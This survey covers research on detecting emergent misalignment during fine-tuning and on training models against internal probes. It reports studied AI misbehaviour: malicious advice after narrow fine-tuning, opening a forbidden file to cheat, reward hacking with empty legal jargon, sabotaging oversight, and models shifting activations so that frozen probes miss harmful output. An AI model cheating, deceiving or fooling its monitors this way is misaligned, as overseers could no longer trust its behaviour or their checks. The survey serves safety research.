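In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

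Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a misaligned model can still refuse such requests while answering harmless questions badly. A team that tested only for refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

The effect is also far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. Bad advice works better than insecure code on small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues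 produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Most tests of internal monitors use these datasets.

### Computing a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the usual recipe:

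1. Write some instructions that ask the model to show the trait and others that ask for the opposite.
2. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each group of answers, and subtract.

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To follow a fine-tuning run, researchers feed in the same neutral prompts at every checkpoint and average the activations. If h₀ is the average before fine-tuning and hₖ the average at checkpoint k, then

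movement = (hₖ − h₀) · v / ‖v‖

In a layer with only two units, if the average activation is (4, 1) for malicious answers and (1, 5) for helpful ones, then v is (3, −4), which has length 5. If fine-tuning shifts the average activation on neutral prompts from (2, 3) to (3, 2), the change is (1, −1) and the movement towards malice is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the use of activation vectors to warn of bad behaviour during fine-tuning, with traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. According to Barez and colleagues, changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. This is criterion evidence for the vectors, but a correlation does not show whether the movement or the behaviour change comes first, or that a vector is specific to its trait. Movement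 along the malice vector might correlate almost as well with changes in sycophancy.

### A monitor tested on new datasets

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested such directions much more strictly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed each direction once, before fine-tuning, and measured movement along all seven every ten training steps.

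For each language model, they fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. They fitted it on runs with four datasets and tested it on 36 runs with three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers to 72 open-ended questions to be misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

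| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The seven directions add information beyond training loss and weight size. The choice of traits also matters, since seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

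Nghiem and colleagues also compared the seven directions with the persona vector, which they rebuilt from Chen's published prompts. They used a linear regression to turn the vector's movement into a prediction. With the same kind of regression, the seven directions ranked checkpoints no better than the persona vector did. They did better only with more flexible methods, which can use combinations of traits. With a random forest, the persona vector flagged fewer safe checkpoints (8.4%) than the seven directions did, but missed more dangerous ones (14.7%).

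The 468 checkpoints provide limited evidence about false alarms because only 12 of the 36 runs stayed safe throughout. All 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which moved the activations little. The monitor raised no alarms in these runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

In a second experiment with a harder control, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all the models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. This is good discriminant evidence because the two sets of runs differed only in the content of the answers.

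That result depended on the pattern across the seven directions. In longer runs on harmless data, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of movement flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step count and a long harmless run to the calibration data removed nearly all of these false alarms.

### What the directions respond to

The traits' names are a poor guide to what the monitor detects. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in movement between runs, and harmlessness and helpfulness fell along it as power-seeking rose. Monitoring honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, almost as few as monitoring all seven traits, even though the criterion for danger was general misalignment rather than dishonesty. The most useful traits also differed between language models. Nghiem and colleagues advise against reading the directions as separate measures of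 seven traits.

Traits overlap in other work too. In *PERSONA* (2026), which combines vectors to control a model's personality, the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. Pushing a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, though this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. A rise along one of these vectors is therefore weak evidence about which trait has changed.

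A direction computed before fine-tuning might also stop representing its trait as the model changes. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring for ordinary training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned a small model on toxic comments and found that probes trained beforehand still ranked a toxic response above a non-toxic one about 96% of the time, though they used only one seed. (Training a model directly on probe scores raises separate problems.)

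*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona. If fine-tuning replaces the usual helpful assistant persona with another, a vector computed from the assistant may become less accurate when a team needs it to detect bad behaviour.

### Whether the alarm comes first

The monitor does worst on lead time. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute screening tool for deciding when to run behavioural tests.

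This result is unsurprising because they fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. Even a perfect fit would therefore give no advance warning. To test whether the activations predict later misalignment, they could fit the same seven movements to the rate 20 or 50 steps later.

The crossing time is also noisy. If the judge can score all 72 answers, a checkpoint needs at least five misaligned answers to cross the threshold. A model whose true rate of misaligned answers is 4% would give five or more about one time in six. A lead or lag of one checkpoint (ten steps) in a single run therefore means very little.

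Measurements taken before fine-tuning would give the earliest warning. Chen's team projected training examples onto a persona vector to find data likely to induce a trait. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. A monitor that runs during training should have to predict bad behaviour better than these earlier measurements do, and better than training loss does.

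### Sudden changes inside the adapter

Several studies look for a sudden internal change instead of gradual movement. They mostly use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, a pair of matrices whose product is added to those weights. In a rank-1 adapter, each matrix is a single vector, so researchers can plot how the adapter's direction changes during training.

Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-1 adapter learned its misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the timing using order parameters, a physics term for quantities that are small in one regime and large in another. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the size of the gradient peaked well before behaviour changed, so it could serve as an early warning.

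A gradient peak takes almost no compute to detect, and it came before the bad behaviour. However, it is doubtful that the peak is specific to bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in Arnold and Lörch's analysis, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak may therefore mostly reflect a change in how the model writes, which harmless fine-tuning would also cause.

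Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the internal transition in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's position at each step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

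The value is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back.

Gradients spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and no such spike appeared when the third phase made the model misaligned again. Gradients also jumped when the data switched from risky to safe, so an alarm based on gradient size would have gone off while the model was being repaired.

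This failure weakens the case for using the transition as a warning, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The comparison with behaviour is also indirect, because Rao and colleagues compared the spike from the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a larger, rank-32 adapter. They describe the two versions as behaving similarly, but the timing may have differed.

In the same study, a few dozen safe examples at first seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it against renewed training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A monitor fitted to the original data might have learned to detect long answers.

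### A feature that responds to small amounts of bad data

Wang and colleagues found a more sensitive signal in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added or subtracted each one to see how behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona feature, is normally active on passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because these tests changed the feature directly, they provide causal evidence that correlations with persona vectors can't.

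They then varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while misalignment appeared in their tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Each point comes from a separate model trained on a different mixture, so the result shows that the feature's activity rises at a lower share of bad data than misalignment does. It doesn't show that the feature changes at an earlier training step, although they describe the result as detecting bad behaviour earlier.

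Either the models trained on 5% bad data had become slightly misaligned in ways the 44 test prompts did not detect, or the feature gave false alarms. Results from a model trained to cheat on coding problems favour the first explanation. It also scored 0% on the main misalignment test while its toxic persona feature was more active than before, but in other tests it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

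The toxic persona feature captures only part of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified features that became less active in misaligned models and showed that reactivating them could restore good behaviour. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature would miss a model that had mainly lost its helpful features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained a set of misalignment-related features during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

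### What the judge and the measure have in common

All of these results depend on a language model that judges answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. If the judge is given the same description, the vector and the judge's scores rely on the same definition of the trait. For example, if the description of "evil" emphasises cruel language, both will respond to cruel language and agree well, even if both miss a model that politely sabotages its user's work.

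Nghiem and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their main criterion measures how well an answer fits human values in general, without referring to the seven traits. They also validated the monitor against a second test, and the two agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints. This test consists of 20 prompts for each of the monitor's seven traits, so it is conceptually closer to the monitor than the main criterion is. They nonetheless present it as independent because it uses different prompts and a different judge.

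Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the same answers under the same instructions and agreed with GPT-4o about which of the 36 final models were dangerous. This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but a flaw in the instructions could still have affected both judges. Agreement on individual answers was lower (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Schreiber and Goldstein measured similar agreement between their own two judges (a kappa of 0.65), which they call moderate. The overall rates are more reliable than the individual grades because they average over many answers.

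A single rate also hides which kinds of bad behaviour a model shows. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight types of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. They add that the usual rate depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. A monitor fitted to that rate will have the same faults.

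### Behavioural tests as the rival

A team could instead question the model at every checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with 240 unfinished sentences, sampling three completions of each. In the seven runs that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint where the model was not significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. They picked these checkpoints after the runs finished, but a team could do much the same during training by returning to an earlier checkpoint once a test failed. Fine-tuning runs are short and checkpoints are easy to keep, so lead time matters less here than in a long pretraining run.

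The internal monitor takes less computation per checkpoint because it needs only activations on 115 prompts, without generating or judging answers. But it has to be calibrated first for each language model. Nghiem and colleagues did this with 12 fine-tuning runs per model, each with 13 checkpoints and 72 answers per checkpoint, for a total of 11,232 answers. Testing a new run directly at every checkpoint takes 936 answers. The monitor therefore reduces the total number of answers needed only after a dozen further runs of the same model, not counting the computation used to train the calibration runs.

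Those savings also depend on new runs resembling the old ones. When the team applied monitors fitted on the smaller models to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's runs cut the misses to 16.4%. Phi-4, another 14-billion-weight model, needed no refitting. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about a fifth of dangerous checkpoints in runs that trained all the weights, and they failed on models that started out misaligned.

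Calibration also needs enough examples of dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice datasets, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on harmful advice. When they left out extreme sports as well, it missed 68%, because three of the four language models then had few or no dangerous checkpoints to use for calibration. A team would have no such examples for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet produced on purpose.

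Internal measures would be most valuable for a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Nghiem and colleagues chose activations over written answers partly for this reason, but they did not test such models. Their criterion could not have identified one, because they counted a checkpoint as safe whenever its answers looked safe. A proper test would require models with a known hidden disposition that researchers had trained to pass the behavioural tests.

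## What happens when training optimises a measure

The monitors of emergent misalignment tracked fine-tuning without influencing it. A team could also train a model until a probe for harmful answers stops detecting any. The team then couldn't tell from the probe alone whether the model had stopped writing harmful answers or its activations had changed in a way that the probe misses.

### Direct and indirect optimisation

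Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, is that a measure tends to become unreliable when it is used as a target. This happens because the measure also responds to things other than the property it is meant to track. If nobody optimises the measure, those other influences only add noise or bias. Once training optimises it, changing them becomes one way to improve the score, and often the easiest.

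Training optimises a measure directly when the measure is part of the loss or reward, because every weight update is then computed partly to improve it. People optimise it indirectly when they use it to choose between runs, checkpoints or training recipes.

Indirect optimisation, such as choosing among trained networks, is usually weaker than training on the measure directly. Suppose a team trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the best score on a measure that correlates 0.6 with the property the team cares about. If both are normally distributed, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, but the chosen network's expected value on the property will be only about 1.1 standard deviations above. The choice still improves the property, but by less than it improves the score. Direct optimisation may not improve the property at all, because gradient descent can produce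 networks unlike any of the 20, and the correlation may not hold for them.

### Training against a frozen probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal for making models safer. For harmfulness they chose two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted a probe to tell 750 harmful answers from 750 harmless ones, then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps. At each step the model answered a few prompts, and every token of its answers added to the loss

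max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it had been.

When the probe stayed frozen, its loss went to zero, but a separate grader still scored the answers' harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both models and every type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together past the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose the probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at 0. If training lowers both scores by 4, the probe classes every answer as harmless, even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

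This is why new probes fitted to the trained models still worked. They reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Updating the probe during training

In other runs, Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled answers but the model's current activations. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during a run. This time harmfulness fell substantially, and general ability stayed close to its original level.

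However, the models did not learn to refuse. At the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. The models instead changed the subject, gave answers with no usable content or, particularly in Mistral's case, produced disrupted text. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so any of these responses could lower it.

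The results for honesty were cleaner. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type, and its answers stayed coherent. They selected checkpoints by their score on those same prompts, which probably inflates the figures a little, but the standard error with 100 prompts is only about 0.05, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

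New probes could still detect both properties after training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. But the dishonesty figures come from the dataset used to fit the probes. On MASK, a new probe reached only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training, so dishonesty was harder to detect there even before training. In one harmless dessert recipe, a new harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A probe that responds to a dangerous topic shows that the model still represents the topic, but a safety signal has to detect dangerous answers.

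### Keeping the gradient out of the activations

Training can also degrade the monitor a team had beforehand. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment and tracked the original probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used for training was kept up to date.

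They then continued one Mistral run to 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this, as it could if all the scores had shifted uniformly. New linear probes recovered an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. The model's activations also grew during the run until some tokens passed a size limit beyond which the training code ignored them. The loss could therefore be low because tokens were being ignored.

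Fel and colleagues trace the damage to one of two ways in which training can lower a probe's score:

change in score = effect of writing different answers + effect of representing the same answers differently

If the gradient passes through the probe into the model's activations, training uses both. If the score is only a reinforcement learning reward, with no gradient through the activations, training pushes directly only on the first. In their harmfulness runs, the same probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when used as a reward. As a check, they took a model trained on a loss computed from its written answers and added a penalty whose gradient passed through the probe. On Mistral, this addition alone lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67.

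In the strongest demonstration, Qwen3.5-9B played an arithmetic game in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. It was given a range for the target, but the exact value was in a file that the prompt forbade it to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When Fel and colleagues subtracted an internal score for forbidden actions from the reward, cheating nearly vanished and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%, averaged over three seeds. Subtracting a score based on a random direction had no such effect. The models trained with the forbidden-action score also stopped cheating at chess puzzles, which they had not trained on.

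This result is convincing because opening a file is an observable action, so the researchers could check the outcome without relying on the probe. It also confirms that the gradient matters. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150 when training used a gradient through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other versions. However, the model could also get full marks honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Penalising cheating may work less well where honest work earns a lower score.

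A model can still exploit the score through the text it writes, even when the gradient is kept out of the activations. In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original model, and training lowered harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, both of which scored low on harmfulness.

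Wehner and Fritz found something similar for toxicity. They had Gemma-3-1B write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and used either a text classifier or probes to pick the least and most toxic response to each comment. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic response to the most toxic one.

| Source of the choices | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
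|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. Surprisingly, training on a classifier that sees only text (first row) damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own judgements did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning to choose by a distinction has to keep that distinction in its activations. Another possible reason is that the probes only sorted responses from the original model, so no gradient passed through them. In a separate experiment where the gradient did pass through a frozen probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning, and toxicity was hardly lower (35% against 38%). All these results come from one seed and 100 test prompts, so the ordering is tentative.

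### Damage to measures that training did not use

A measure can lose its meaning even if it is not part of the loss. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They also logged a score for how lawyerly each answer looked, which had no influence on training. This score measured text rather than activations, but an internal measure could lose its meaning in the same way.

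| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Lawyerly appearance, from 0 to 1 | 0.836 | 0.982 |

The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed. The model filled the available space, and its responses usually lacked the required final line with the answer. It answered roughly 35 questions and got about 66% of them right, so it may not have become worse at law.

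Sahoo and Shenk intended the diagnostic as a warning of empty legal style, and its high value was accurate, but it was still a poor warning. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also included, so it mostly repeated information already in the reward. It was also saturated. It had little room to rise from its value of 0.836 before training, and at 0.982 it could hardly distinguish this model from a much worse one. A check of whether case names looked plausible was no more useful, because every name they extracted from the trained model's responses to one set of test questions passed. The share of responses containing an answer would have revealed the problem immediately.

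Training on data that resembles a test can also make the test less reliable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in Anthropic's evaluation of agentic misalignment, which tests whether a model acting on its own will do something harmful. The rate of misalignment on that evaluation fell, but misalignment on held-out automated audits did not. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment more generally.

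Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is about the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that monitors read. It warns that a developer can put pressure on many properties it meant to keep out of training, and then draw badly mistaken conclusions from its evaluations. Gaming a perplexity limit would apply the same kind of pressure deliberately.

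Even careful researchers select checkpoints by their measures. Fel and colleagues considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts, to exclude models that refuse too much. Their chosen Mistral model answered exactly 80% of those prompts but only 67% of new ones. The new prompts were somewhat harder, since the original model's rate also fell, from 98% to 91%. The rest of the drop may come from selecting the checkpoint on the first set.

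### Putting spectral entropy in the loss

Optimising an internal measure can also do what researchers want. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss and colleagues (2024) added a regularisation term to the training loss that penalises the spectral entropy of a network's weight matrices. On the arithmetic tasks used to study grokking, networks without regularisation tended to memorise the training data and stay complex indefinitely. Networks trained with the new term generalised and ended up less complex than those trained with weight decay alone. According to Truong and colleagues, the approach achieved compression ratios of 30 to 40.

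The evidence for lower complexity is weaker than the evidence for generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity by how far they could compress the weights, partly by lowering their rank, and a penalty on spectral entropy already pushes the weights towards lower rank. Test accuracy isn't calculated from the spectrum, so it provides an independent check.

Training can reduce even this penalty by enlarging one singular value without shrinking the others. Suppose a matrix has four singular values of 1, for an effective rank of 4. If one of them grows to 17, their shares of the total become 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The effective rank falls to 1.8, although the matrix still uses all four directions. Weight decay discourages this because it penalises the large value.

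This works when training against a frozen harmfulness probe doesn't, partly because the arithmetic tasks have solutions that use few directions, so a network can lower its entropy and fit the training data at the same time. With the frozen probe, it was easier for the models to move all their activations across a boundary than to change their answers.

Researchers also lose less by optimising spectral entropy. Training with the regulariser makes low entropy poor evidence that a network has generalised, but they can still measure generalisation directly on unseen examples. A team worried about deception wants an internal measure precisely because it doesn't trust the model's behaviour, so it may have no other way to check for deception once training has made the measure unreliable.

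A measure can therefore be useful to optimise without being a good alarm, and vice versa. It is useful to optimise if training on it improves an independent criterion, even if it predicts nothing when training doesn't optimise it.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools reveal. If a developer detects bad thoughts and penalises them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*).

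Neel Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that this research should not be off limits. All training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda adds that interpretability has not yet proved useful as a final test of safety: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

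Critics replying to Nanda were most concerned with keeping a detector that training has not touched. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still examine the written reasoning, and then the activations behind it. If a developer trains on activations and stops seeing bad behaviour, the activations may no longer reveal it, and the developer has no deeper level to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

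Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, sharpened the argument by making such training part of its plans. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes to break each training update into understandable parts and choose which of them the model learns from. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice could learn the maths without the voice. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns to express the concept another way. Goodfire says that other methods avoid "fighting backprop", meaning working against what the model would learn from the data. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* grants that this differs from penalising bad thoughts, but doubts that the difference is enough to stop optimisation from degrading the tool.

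The experiments support Mowshowitz's claim about fixed detectors, because a probe that the gradient passes through can become almost useless within 50 updates. The experiments also count against the stronger claim that the model's internals become unreadable, because new linear probes recovered most of the signal each time. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire and so have an interest in the outcome, but they also reported the most damaging result, the fall to 0.30.

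Nanda worries most that repeatedly refitting a probe during training might eventually produce a model that probes can't read. This is still an open question. A frozen probe may be a poor training signal, but a new probe would probably still work afterwards. Refitting improves the training signal but puts more pressure on what the team will later want to measure.

Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased the directions that encoded an unwanted feature in a toy network and let training continue. With 20 or more steps between erasures, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could decode (R² of 0.90 to 0.93). With 10 or fewer steps, a linear probe could decode almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe could still decode the feature almost perfectly, and the network still used it.

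For example, suppose two units have the same sign when the feature is present and opposite signs when it is absent, and each unit is positive half the time in both cases. No weighted sum of the two separates the cases, but their product does.

The language models showed little sign of such a code. In one run of one model, nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 after 400 updates, about as much as in a control without any penalty on harmfulness. Libon and colleagues found that some later layers became harder to read when they refitted the probe from scratch at every step, in runs of only 50 steps. These experiments were all far shorter than a frontier training run, and none involved a model that was trying to hide something.

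### Held-out measures, refitting and independence

The most basic safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. Goodfire suggests using quick tools during training and more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for the final test. It concedes that tools built on the same assumptions can fail together.

A team must also avoid using a held-out measure to make decisions. If it rejects ten recipes because an audit flagged them and releases the eleventh because that one passed, the team has selected for passing the audit. It could keep one measure for choosing between recipes and another for a final check, record every use of the second, and replace the second once it has influenced a choice. The same applies to a persona vector that the team has already used to filter its training data.

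Refitting shows whether a probe failed because the property disappeared or because its representation changed. Fel and colleagues recommend reporting how much of the monitor had to change for it to work again:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Try a different layer.
5. Use a different model to judge the inputs or outputs.

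If only the third step succeeds, for example, the model probably still represents the property, but in a form that ordinary probes miss. Unlike the other steps, the fifth provides no evidence about what the trained model represents.

Refitting the probe requires new examples with reliable labels. These are easy to find for toxic comments, but a team looking for hidden aims may have none. The new probe also needs control tasks and a new threshold, and the team should test it on the trained model's own answers as well as on a standard dataset. Without these checks, it could flag harmless text, such as any recipe that contains the word "bomb".

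Using many probes does not guarantee that they are independent. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but all were linear probes trained on one layer with labels from the same classifier. Moving to another layer may not help either. Fel and colleagues applied their loss at layer 19, and the original probes deteriorated from about layer 6 onwards.

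The best check on an optimised measure is an observation that training can't alter without changing the behaviour itself, such as a record of which files a model opened. No such record exists for a disposition that a model never acts on during testing. The nearest substitute is to plant a known disposition in a model, train it against one measure, and see whether a second measure still detects the disposition. A team should run this test before relying on the second measure in a real run, and the test should last for at least as many updates as the real run.
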